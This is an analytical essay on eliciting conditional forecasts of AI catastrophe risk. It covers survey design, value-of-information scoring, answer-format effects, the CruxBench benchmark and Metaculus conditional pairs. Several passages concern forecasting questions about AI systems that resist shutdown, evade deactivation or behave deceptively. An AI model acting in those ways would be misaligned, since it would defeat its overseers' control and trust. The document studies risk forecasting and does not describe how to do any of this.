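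People who see a warning still have to decide which number to change. The forecaster in the example could lower the 0.5% to 0.33%, lower the 30% to 20%, or raise P(U) from 0.1% to 0.15%. Survey respondents gave P(U) first and apparently couldn't change it later. Anyone who realised that their P(U) was too low would have had to lower one of the other numbers instead, which would make the crux look less important than they think it is.

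The test is also much stricter for skeptics. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of a crux at 30%, an error of a fraction of a percentage point is enough to break the rule.

Answers that pass the test may still not reflect what a person believes. FRI calculates the forecast for a negative answer, P(U|not c), instead of asking for it. The skeptics' highest-scoring near-term question in the 2023 project was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. In the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues published, the median skeptic's calculated forecast if this didn't happen is 0.02%, down from about 0.1%. The median skeptic also gave a 95% chance that it wouldn't happen. Someone with both forecasts would be almost certain that they will soon cut their own forecast by four-fifths. The medians may come from different people,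 and some skeptics might accept this implication, but the project didn't ask them about it.

Asking for the fourth number would expose more contradictions. McCaslin and colleagues later did this with conditional pairs on Metaculus, where forecasters give a probability under each answer to the crux. A consistent forecaster's P(U) must lie between those two probabilities.

### Very small numbers

The form of a question can change the answer a great deal, even among specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey from late 2023 that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the researchers estimated the probability for each of a set of dates, and the other half estimated the number of years for each of a set of probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance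 within 34 years, and the second group's within 17.

Other researchers in the same survey answered a question about all occupations instead of all tasks. Their date for a 50% chance was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The questions also differed in other ways; for example, only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know whether asking for dates or probabilities produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave both equal weight. An interviewer who wants to know whether a low forecast depends on doubt that powerful AI will arrive could get a different answer by asking about jobs instead of tasks.

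The effect can be far larger when probabilities are close to zero. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues at FRI, changing the answer format shifted estimates of existential risk by a factor of almost a million. A full factor of a million is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

The answer format may change relative risk, because there is little reason to expect it to multiply P(U) and P(U|c) by the same factor. The conditional forecast is often much further from zero than the original one. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% when asked for a percentage but "one in a million" when asked for odds. In both formats, they might say that their forecast would rise to 10% if AI shut many people out of ordinary life, since 10% is a familiar number either way. Their relative risk would be 100 when asked for percentages and 100,000 when asked for odds.

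To be consistent with a forecast of one in a million, this forecaster would also have to give the event a probability of at most one in 100,000. If they gave it 0.5%, like the superforecaster in the scoring example, the software would flag the contradiction, but it couldn't show whether the 0.5%, the 10% or the one in a million was wrong. Using one format throughout makes a person's answers easier to compare, but it doesn't show which relative risk to believe.

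### One minute, twenty minutes and an hour

The conditional-tree study's superforecasters rated most of the questions in both the one-minute and the twenty-minute rounds, about two months apart. For the 2030 questions, their VOI scores correlated at 0.03 between rounds, which is almost no relationship. Of the eight people, two were fairly consistent, five showed no relationship or a slightly negative one, and one had no first-round answers available. The probabilities people gave to the cruxes correlated at 0.37 between rounds, and their conditional forecasts at 0.2.

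The scores for the superforecaster in the scoring example changed greatly between the two occasions. On the first, "AI shuts people out of ordinary life" scored 1.8% of maximum VOI, and the question about extinction-level pathogens scored 43%. On the second, the AI question, with the same wording, scored 25%, and the pathogen question scored 1.2%. If FRI had stopped after the first round, we would have concluded that this person's view of AI risk depended mostly on engineered diseases.

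The fall for pathogens may be due to a change in wording, since the first draft left blank the thresholds for how infectious and lethal the virus had to be. But a change in wording can't explain the rise for the other question. It also can't easily explain why the question about revenue from deep learning scored zero for every respondent in the first round and came second among the 2030 questions in the next.

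The correlations between rounds were much higher for later questions, at 0.99 for VOI scores and 0.92 for conditional forecasts. However, one person gave the question about a million deaths an extremely high score both times, and a single extreme value can produce a high correlation almost by itself. For the four lowest-scoring of the later questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. The study therefore shows that one unusual opinion was stable, which is useful when looking for the premise a forecast depends on, but it doesn't show that people's ordinary ratings were stable.

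Some of the changes may reflect learning, since people had more time to think and two months of news. Even then, the twenty-minute answers may not be final, because the 2023 project suggests that answers can keep changing after the first few minutes. Its participants answered two questions twice, in nearly the same form, spending about ten minutes on one version and about an hour on the other. The table gives group medians, and the two medians for each question may come from different people.

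| Question and group | P(c): ten minutes | P(c): one hour | Forecast if it happens: ten minutes | Forecast if it happens: one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous capabilities: skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous capabilities: concerned | 40% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Two AI disasters with growing death tolls: skeptics | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
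| Two AI disasters with growing death tolls: concerned | 9% | 5% | 37% | 17% |

The skeptics' conditional forecast was about four times as high in the one-hour version of both questions, while the probability they gave to the event hardly changed. For the evaluators' finding, the median skeptic's POM VOI rose from 0.05% to 0.90%. Two questions are limited evidence, but they suggest that skeptics who answer quickly may say "no change" or give a number close to their current forecast, and only later work out what the event would mean.

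This matters because 33 of the 37 sets of forecasts in that project were ten-minute answers. The skeptics may have been more responsive to near-term events than the results indicate. Even so, most of the ten-minute medians would still be at or below 1% if we multiplied them by four, so haste alone can't explain why so few events changed the skeptics' forecasts much.

### When the starting forecast moves

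Relative risk and POM VOI also depend on P(U), which can change too. When seven of the superforecasters worked through the sixteen futures, five had the same P(U) as in July 2023. The other two had raised theirs, one from 1% to 4.2% and the other from 0.1% to 0.4%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether events or the exercise itself had changed these two people's minds.

A fourfold rise in P(U) can greatly reduce a crux's score. Suppose the superforecaster in the scoring example had started at 0.4% instead of 0.1% and given the same other two answers. Relative risk would fall from 100 to 25, the share of risk passing through the event from 50% to 12.5%, and POM VOI from 25% to about 4.5%. The event would no longer look like the main thing the forecast depended on, even though the forecaster's opinion of it was the same.

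Part of the rise in the group's mean, from 0.25% to 0.94%, comes from the way the team combined the answers. The eight original forecasts added up to about 2%. Even if the person who dropped out had forecast zero, the two increases would bring the total for the other seven to about 5.5%, so their mean would be at most 0.79%. The team got 0.94% by averaging the seven probabilities for each future, separately averaging the seven extinction forecasts for that future, and then multiplying the averages.

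Averaging people's answers before multiplying them can produce a higher risk than any of them would estimate. Suppose one person thinks a certain future is 50% likely and carries a 1% risk of extinction, while another thinks it is 1% likely and carries a 50% risk. Each person's answers imply a 0.5% chance of extinction from that future. Averaging first gives a 25.5% likelihood and a 25.5% risk, which multiply to a 6.5% chance of extinction. The high figure of 0.94% suggests that something similar happened among the superforecasters, with those who thought an alarming future more likely tending to think it less dangerous. If so, people may have been picturing different versions of the same event.

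### Guessing someone else's answers

Experts have little time for long surveys, so researchers may want other people to answer in the experts' place. In the conditional-tree study, five people stood in for the worried experts. For each period, they picked and ranked the ten questions they thought those experts would find most informative. McCaslin and colleagues then compared these rankings with the ratings that real experts gave to the questions that survived.

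For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' scores had a strong negative correlation with the experts' POM VOI, so the questions they thought experts would value tended to be ones experts found uninformative. For example, experts gave a high rating to autonomous purchasing, which was a random pick from the bottom half. For later questions, the stand-ins did moderately well, and their scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with the experts'.

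These correlations cover only a handful of questions, each with four to six expert answers. The experts' own ratings were probably unstable too, and even a perfect stand-in can't predict an answer that the expert would change a month later. The result is still a problem for the study because the experts never saw most of the questions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rejected 2030 questions might have scored better with the experts than those the team kept.

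The failure also suggests that we can know someone's arguments well without knowing what would change their mind. An interviewer who thinks they have found a skeptic's hidden premise should therefore ask for a conditional forecast before concluding that the skeptic's forecast depends on that premise. Blake accepted that the moderator's explanation of Blake's low forecast might be fair, but this polite agreement doesn't show how much the forecast would change if the premise did.

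### What people picture when a crux resolves

Very different events can meet the same fixed criteria for a question. Rosenberg and colleagues, crediting Alex Lawsen with the suggestion, point out that skeptics and concerned people could therefore imagine different events when they answer it. If we ask whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system that holds out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

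Their best convergent crux, which is about the evaluators' finding, has this problem because the answer depends heavily on what counts as a model that can "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated".

James, the skeptic who pointed out that the models might only barely have these abilities, also noted that the criteria don't require any model to be loose in the world or able to improve itself. He expected a positive finding to make people strengthen their safeguards. Wesley, on the concerned side, said his forecast "varies massively" with what counts as resisting shutdown. Yael called the finding "moderately doomy" but admitted to being confused and to partly contradicting an earlier answer.

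Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose two people agree that a mild version of the finding would leave the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and that a severe version would make it 5%. One thinks a positive resolution has a 98% chance of being mild, so their conditional forecast is about 0.2%. The other thinks it has an 80% chance of being severe, so theirs is about 4%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about twenty, although they agree on how dangerous each version would be.

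Neither person has made a mistake, since the criteria allow both versions and a good conditional forecast should take into account how likely each one is. But their forecasts differ because they expect different versions of the event, and an interviewer looking for the premise a forecast depends on may conclude that they disagree about whether such capabilities are dangerous. Blake, who thought the finding much more likely than the median skeptic did but would hardly have reacted to it, may have had the mild version in mind.

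Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking for separate forecasts on clearly described mild and severe versions, or by asking people to describe how the question would most likely resolve before they give a number. Either approach takes more time, and splitting an event makes each part less likely, which lowers its VOI. Sometimes the bigger problem is that nobody knows who will judge whether the event happened. When Wesley was asked about published examples of instrumental convergence, he wrote that his answers depended so heavily on the judge that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

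### Do people change their minds as they said they would?

McCaslin and colleagues propose the most direct test of a conditional forecast for the 2030 questions, which is to compare people's new P(U) with the P(U) they predicted. No published study has done this with the participants in either FRI project.

The closest thing to evidence so far comes from the concerned participants who became less worried during the 2023 project because governments had started to pay attention to AI. One of them, who went from 21% to 18%, said regulation had not really been "part of my original model". A conditional forecast can include only considerations the forecaster has thought of. If this person had predicted their own reaction before thinking about regulation, they would probably have predicted too small a change, even if they answered honestly.

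The test needn't wait until 2030. One of the 75 questions has a 2026 deadline. It resolves positively if at least two of three things happen:

- respectable journals publish at least three review articles written entirely by AI
- at least three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use
- more than 70% of the authors of the most cited mechanical engineering papers from 2025 say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

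At least two more questions have 2027 deadlines, but they didn't reach the main survey. The superforecasters therefore spent only about a minute on each, and we have already seen how unstable one-minute answers can be.

Questions with a 2030 deadline can also resolve positively before then. The one about deceptive AI is the most likely to do so. McCaslin and colleagues summarise it as a question about a costly incident, but any of three events would meet the full criteria. An inquiry could report that a top developer's system may have acted deceptively, an expert panel could decide that a system which caused at least $10,000 of damage had hidden its plans, or a top developer could report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. The last of these requires no damage and no outside judge.

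A developer's own account of an incident in 2026 could therefore be enough to resolve the question. But no published study has checked the AI incidents reported in 2026 against these criteria, and none has asked the original forecasters whether such incidents changed their minds. If the question resolves through the third route, forecasters who had imagined a costly incident could reasonably say they had a different event in mind.

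A new survey would also have to separate the effect of the crux from the effects of everything else. Two of the seven superforecasters quadrupled their forecasts within a year, even though none of the study's questions had resolved. A predicted rise of 40% would be very hard to detect among changes that large. Researchers would learn more by comparing people. If those who had said a crux would triple their forecasts raised them more than those who had said it wouldn't matter, the conditional forecasts would contain some information, even if everyone's forecast had gone up for other reasons.

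Panels that survey the same people repeatedly are well suited to testing conditional forecasts. To learn whether the people FRI surveyed in spring 2026 could have predicted their own change of view, we would need conditional forecasts they recorded before the events that caused it.

People might also update exactly as they predicted and still be wrong about the risk. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for the score to be useful. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate. The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mostly from questions that resolve within two years. In one large tournament, the average question was open for 214 days. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts forecasting some political questions 25 years ahead could beat simple extrapolation from past rates, though they were much less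 accurate than when forecasting up to two years ahead.

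## Can language models and prediction markets find the cruxes?

Conditional forecasts are expensive to collect from people, and they are unstable. A language model can propose hundreds of cruxes in an afternoon, and a prediction market shows its traders' combined forecast around the clock. Two studies from September and October 2026 test how much of the work such tools could do.

### Scoring a crux by the market's reaction

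Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to test whether language models can find informative questions, however well they answer them. Each trial has four steps:

1. The researchers take an ultimate question from Polymarket, a prediction market, and treat the price of a "yes" contract as P(U). They pick a random window of up to 30 days from the market's life.
2. A model reads the question and up to ten news articles published before the window opens. Without searching the web, it proposes one crux that should resolve within the window.
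3. Another model searches the later news, decides how the crux resolved, and finds the time at which the answer became known.
4. The researchers average the price over the 24 hours before that time and over the 24 hours after it, then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages.

A model's score is its average divergence over all the questions. A crux that the resolving model can't settle counts as zero. When people checked a sample of the resolutions, they agreed with both the answer and the timing in 92.6% of cases.

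One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five of the eight models tested asked, in slightly different words, whether the authorities would announce an arrest. When police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and each of these cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had risen, so that crux scored only 0.002 bits.

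Dai and colleagues conclude that a good crux needs the right resolution criteria as well as the right subject. But when the window opened, a trader would have learned at least as much from news that someone would be arrested and charged as from news of an arrest alone. The score measures only what traders had yet to learn just before the crux resolved. About 64% of the cruxes resolved negatively because nothing had happened by the deadline, and traders can usually see that coming for weeks. A forecast could depend heavily on a premise that was refuted so gradually that no single day's price change was large.

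### What one outcome can show

To calculate VOI for a single crux, we need the crux's probability, P(c), and the forecast under each possible answer. A market shows only the price before the crux resolves and the price after the actual answer is known. For example, nobody can observe what the Louvre price would have been without an arrest. Most cruxes also have no market of their own to supply P(c).

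CruxBench avoids this problem by averaging over many cruxes. A crux's VOI is the average of the divergences for its two answers, weighted by the answers' probabilities, as long as the price before the answer is the average of the possible later prices. Each trial reveals the divergence for the answer that occurs, so each divergence appears with the probability of its answer. A trial therefore gives an unbiased estimate of VOI, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. The researchers don't need to know the crux's probability or see the other branch.

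For any one crux, though, the estimate can be badly wrong. The superforecaster in the scoring example gave a 0.5% chance to AI shutting people out of ordinary life. If a market had the same beliefs, the divergence would be 0.00022 bits in the 199 cases out of 200 where the event didn't happen, about a thirteenth of the true VOI of 0.00286 bits. In the remaining case, it would be 0.529 bits, 185 times the true VOI. Dai and colleagues therefore score models and not individual cruxes, so CruxBench can't identify the best question to ask about a particular forecast.

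The method also depends on prices being consistent over time. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 resolved cruxes and found that, at every price level, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of the average price before. It is harder to check whether the crux caused a given price change, because other news may have arrived the same day. To allow for this, they compare the models with a baseline that picks the time at random.

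### How well the models did

Polymarket had 108,101 markets when the researchers collected their data, and 293 passed the filters. The table shows each model's score, which is based on the divergence, and its rank if we measure the fall in entropy instead.

| | Score (bits) | Rank by score | Rank by fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2 | 3 |
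| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 8 | 4 |
| A random time in the window | 0.007 | – | – |
| The best time, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | – | – |

Only the top three models scored significantly above the random baseline, and the tests did not correct for the number of models. The practical difference was small. Prices changed by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 1.9 points around a random time. No model could reach the hindsight figure, since the largest price change in a month may come from an event nobody could have foreseen.

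The scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the models' results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Such a close match with an independent measure suggests that the scores reflect a real ability, even though there are only eight models. The fall in entropy, shown in the last column, is also an unbiased estimate of VOI, so with enough data the two rankings would agree. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, ranks last by the divergence and fourth by the fall in entropy, and no model significantly beats the random baseline by the fall in entropy. Both results are reasons for caution. Dai and colleagues prefer the divergence because it is usually less noisy when price changes are small.

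All eight models were available by May 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. The correlation suggests that the newer models would score higher, but nobody has published CruxBench results for them. The questions come from markets that have already closed, so a newer model may have seen the outcomes in its training data. Using questions that are still open would avoid this problem.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes would help other forecasters. Three smaller models forecast the ultimate questions from the same news articles, first unaided and then after being told one crux and how it would resolve. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models improved it somewhat, and those from higher-scoring models tended to help more (correlation 0.65). GPT-5.4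 had the third-highest score, but its cruxes helped only modestly. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without revealing much about the outcome.

This test gave the forecasters information from the future, so it shows that the answers were useful, but not that a forecaster benefits from just thinking of the question.

In a simpler check, there was almost no link between cruxes and outcomes. Among 2,152 resolved cruxes, 32.4% resolved positively when the ultimate question ended in "yes" and 29.5% when it ended in "no", a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, a positive answer to some cruxes makes a "yes" on the ultimate question less likely, and those cruxes would offset the others in the pooled figures.

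### Where a model's own forecasts disagree

A question that changes traders' estimates may have little to do with why a particular forecaster gave a particular number. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* is closer to the problem of finding that reason. When a language model forecasts the same event several times, its reasoning varies. The study defines a crux as a factual question that the model answers differently across attempts, where a different answer might have changed its conclusion.

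The researchers used 15 events from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts of each, and 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts of each. They looked for cruxes in three ways:

- *In advance:* a model that hasn't seen the forecasts predicts which factual questions they will disagree about.
- *From one forecast:* a model reads a single finished forecast and lists the premises it depends on.
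- *From many forecasts:* a model compares the forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which they take different sides.

The list from many forecasts is the standard for judging the methods that use fewer resources. To compare two lists, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each, used another model to identify which were equivalent questions, and grouped those. The *overlap* is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

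A low overlap may mean little, because a crux unlike any other forms its own group, which can't contain cruxes from both lists. The researchers therefore calculated a *permutation baseline* by keeping the groups fixed, shuffling the labels that show which list each crux came from, and measuring the overlap again. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both labels after a shuffle, and a group of five has a 95% chance.

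| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The baseline is the overlap expected between two lists of questions if they were interchangeable samples from the same pool. The cruxes named in advance fell below it in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events, so the models named a different kind of question from the ones their forecasts disagreed about. This doesn't show that the named cruxes matched the real points of disagreement worse than random guesses would, because a list of irrelevant questions would score near zero.

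For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would decide the game. One actual disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. On whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy, a model predicted that the forecasts would differ on whether the company had enough cash. The forecasts also differed on a specific bankruptcy-risk score and on what a rival airline's bankruptcy meant for Frontier.

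Some of the mismatch comes from this difference in detail. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes in the basketball test, the gap between overlap and baseline narrowed from about 25 points to 16. But the overlap stayed at about 17%, so the more detailed questions were no more likely to be the right ones. The gap also appeared with three other model families.

Reading the premises from one finished forecast worked much better. On Metaculus, the resulting cruxes matched as well as a random sample from the pool. In basketball, they matched slightly less well and covered only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts, against a baseline of 37.8%.

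The full comparison is also cheap compared with expert interviews. Comparing all 36 pairs of a game's nine forecasts cost an estimated six to eight cents, excluding the cost of producing the forecasts. The number of distinct cruxes was still rising at nine forecasts, so more forecasts would probably have revealed more cruxes.

The study gives every crux equal weight and doesn't measure how far any of them would move a forecast, so the cruxes that the models failed to name may have been unimportant. A model also judged which cruxes matched, and nobody compared its judgments with people's.

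### Should we ask people for their cruxes?

A forecaster who is asked "What is your crux?" has to predict what their own reasoning depends on, and these models were bad at that. This suggests that an interviewer should first get a complete forecast with written reasoning, then look for premises in that reasoning, and then ask for conditional forecasts. If several people have written down their reasoning, comparing two accounts at a time may reveal premises that neither person would have named. Researchers could try this on the millions of words of explanation from FRI's 2022 tournament.

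But the study included no people, and people might not fail in the same way, because the model made each forecast with no memory of the others, whereas an AI safety researcher who has argued about catastrophe for years can remember which arguments changed their mind.

A model's attempts also vary for reasons that have no close human equivalent. In the basketball test, each forecast used one of three scouting reports on each team, so two forecasts could disagree about a fact because only one of the reports mentioned it. On Metaculus, models ran separate web searches for each forecast, while the model predicting the cruxes saw only the question. Models were hardly any better at predicting the cruxes in their own forecasts than in another model's, so the results provide little evidence about self-knowledge in particular.

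The evidence about people is limited and comes from other work. In FRI's 2023 project, a few concerned participants underestimated how much governments' interest in AI would reassure them, which seems to be a similar failure.

Comparing many forecasts also has a weakness that matters when the forecasts are very low. If a model accepts a premise in every attempt, comparing the attempts can't reveal that premise as a crux. Felix is 99.99% sure of premise D. If we could collect 30 independent forecasts from him, each accepting or rejecting D with his own probabilities, there would be only a 0.3% chance that any of them rejected it. Comparing Felix's forecast with Greta's would reveal D immediately. To find a premise like this, researchers need forecasts from people or models that disagree, and more attempts by the same forecaster won't help much.

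### Low probabilities and missing markets

CruxBench's filters would exclude almost any market on AI catastrophe. Dai and colleagues used only markets that had resolved and attracted at least about $10,000 in trading. They also dropped periods in which the price stayed within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, because little uncertainty remained. A question about 2100 won't resolve in time to be included, and a trader who correctly bets on human extinction can't collect the winnings. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that we need conditional forecasts from informed people because markets can't converge on good answers to very long-run questions.

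If a busy, well-informed market put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, the forecast's entropy would be 0.0114 bits. Even a crux that settled the question completely would therefore score less on average than the 0.016 bits that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on ordinary questions. Dividing by the maximum, as POM VOI does, would correct for this difference in scale.

Averaging scores over many markets wouldn't solve the problem of rare answers. If researchers had 293 such markets, each with a crux like the superforecaster's 0.5% event, there would be a 23% chance that none of the cruxes resolved positively, in which case the average score would be about a thirteenth of the true value. Researchers also can't average over hundreds of independent cases, because there is only one question about AI catastrophe, with a few variants.

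Automated systems for writing questions may discard improbable events too. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions and splits the most important ones into parts. The system reduced more than 300 candidate questions to 16. One of its checks flags a question as trivial if the estimated probability is below 2% or above 98%. This saves money on ordinary subjects, but the events that would most alarm a skeptic often have probabilities below 2%. The check would flag the superforecaster's event and the pair of AI disasters to which FRI's median skeptic gave a 0.2% chance.

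Researchers could use a language model instead of a market and ask it directly for P(c) and for P(U) under each answer. They could repeat the questions as often as they liked, or change one premise in the prompt and keep the rest fixed, which is hard to do with a person. Its responses would show what the model's forecast depended on, but their usefulness as a guide to the real risk would depend on how well the model forecasts.

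Language models were already good at short-range questions by spring 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that professional forecasters still beat the best bots in May 2026 but that the bots were steadily improving. If the trend continued linearly, bots using a single prompt would overtake the professionals around June 2027.

Limiting how high or low their probabilities can go helps bots in tournaments, but it would be a problem when looking for the crux of a very low forecast. In autumn 2025, 38% of the prize-winning bots had such limits, and they tended to do better than the other winners. The limits make sense because a single overconfident mistake can erase a season's gains. But a bot that never goes below 1% would publish the same forecast whether its underlying estimate was 0.1% or one in a million. If a red flag raised that estimate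 from 0.1% to 1%, the published forecast wouldn't change.

### Asking for both branches

A forecasting platform can ask people to forecast the branch that a market never shows. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) presents a format with a "parent" question, which serves as the crux, and a "child" question, which serves as the ultimate question. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves positively and once assuming it resolves negatively. In the site's example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's Bing search engine reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't.

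The two numbers and a forecast for the parent are enough to calculate VOI for that one crux. For instance, if Bing had a 10% chance of reaching 5%, the question would have a POM VOI of about 0.4%. Metaculus ran a tournament built around such pairs, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), from October 2023 to December 2024. Metaculus also lets users make conditional forecasts of quantities, such as a date or an amount.

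Users forecast both branches, but the site scores only the one that happens. Honest answers still give forecasters the best expected score, but they gain little by thinking hard about an unlikely parent. If the superforecaster's 0.5% event were the parent, the 10% forecast that made it so informative would be scored only once in 200 times.

The pairs on AI catastrophe suggest that results can be poor when few people take part. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, the market with apparently only two traders, is hard to reconcile with separate markets and nearly contradicts itself. Its pair on the shutdown of a power-seeking AI implies that P(U) is at least 13%, while its pair on revenue from deep learning implies that P(U) is at most 13%, because it puts extinction at 13% if revenue doubles every two years and 5% if it doesn't.

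Both pairs can hold only if P(U) is exactly 13%, which would require certainty that no such shutdown would happen and that revenue would keep doubling. The pairs come from the same page on the same date, so their poor fit isn't due to the passage of time.

More participants would help with errors like this, but a crowd's combined forecast doesn't show each person's premises. In January 2025, the median of 44 forecasts on lbiii's Metaculus question about extinction from AI was 1.0%, while the mean was 19.1%, so the higher half must have averaged about 37% or more. A crux could greatly change the views of either half and barely change the median.

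Metaculus shows how forecasts are distributed under each condition. If one chart has most people near 1% and the other has a few more people near 30%, some forecasters clearly think the crux matters. But the charts don't show which forecasts came from the same person. To find the premise on which a skeptic's low forecast depends, a researcher needs to see that the same person gave 0.1% under one condition and 30% under the other.
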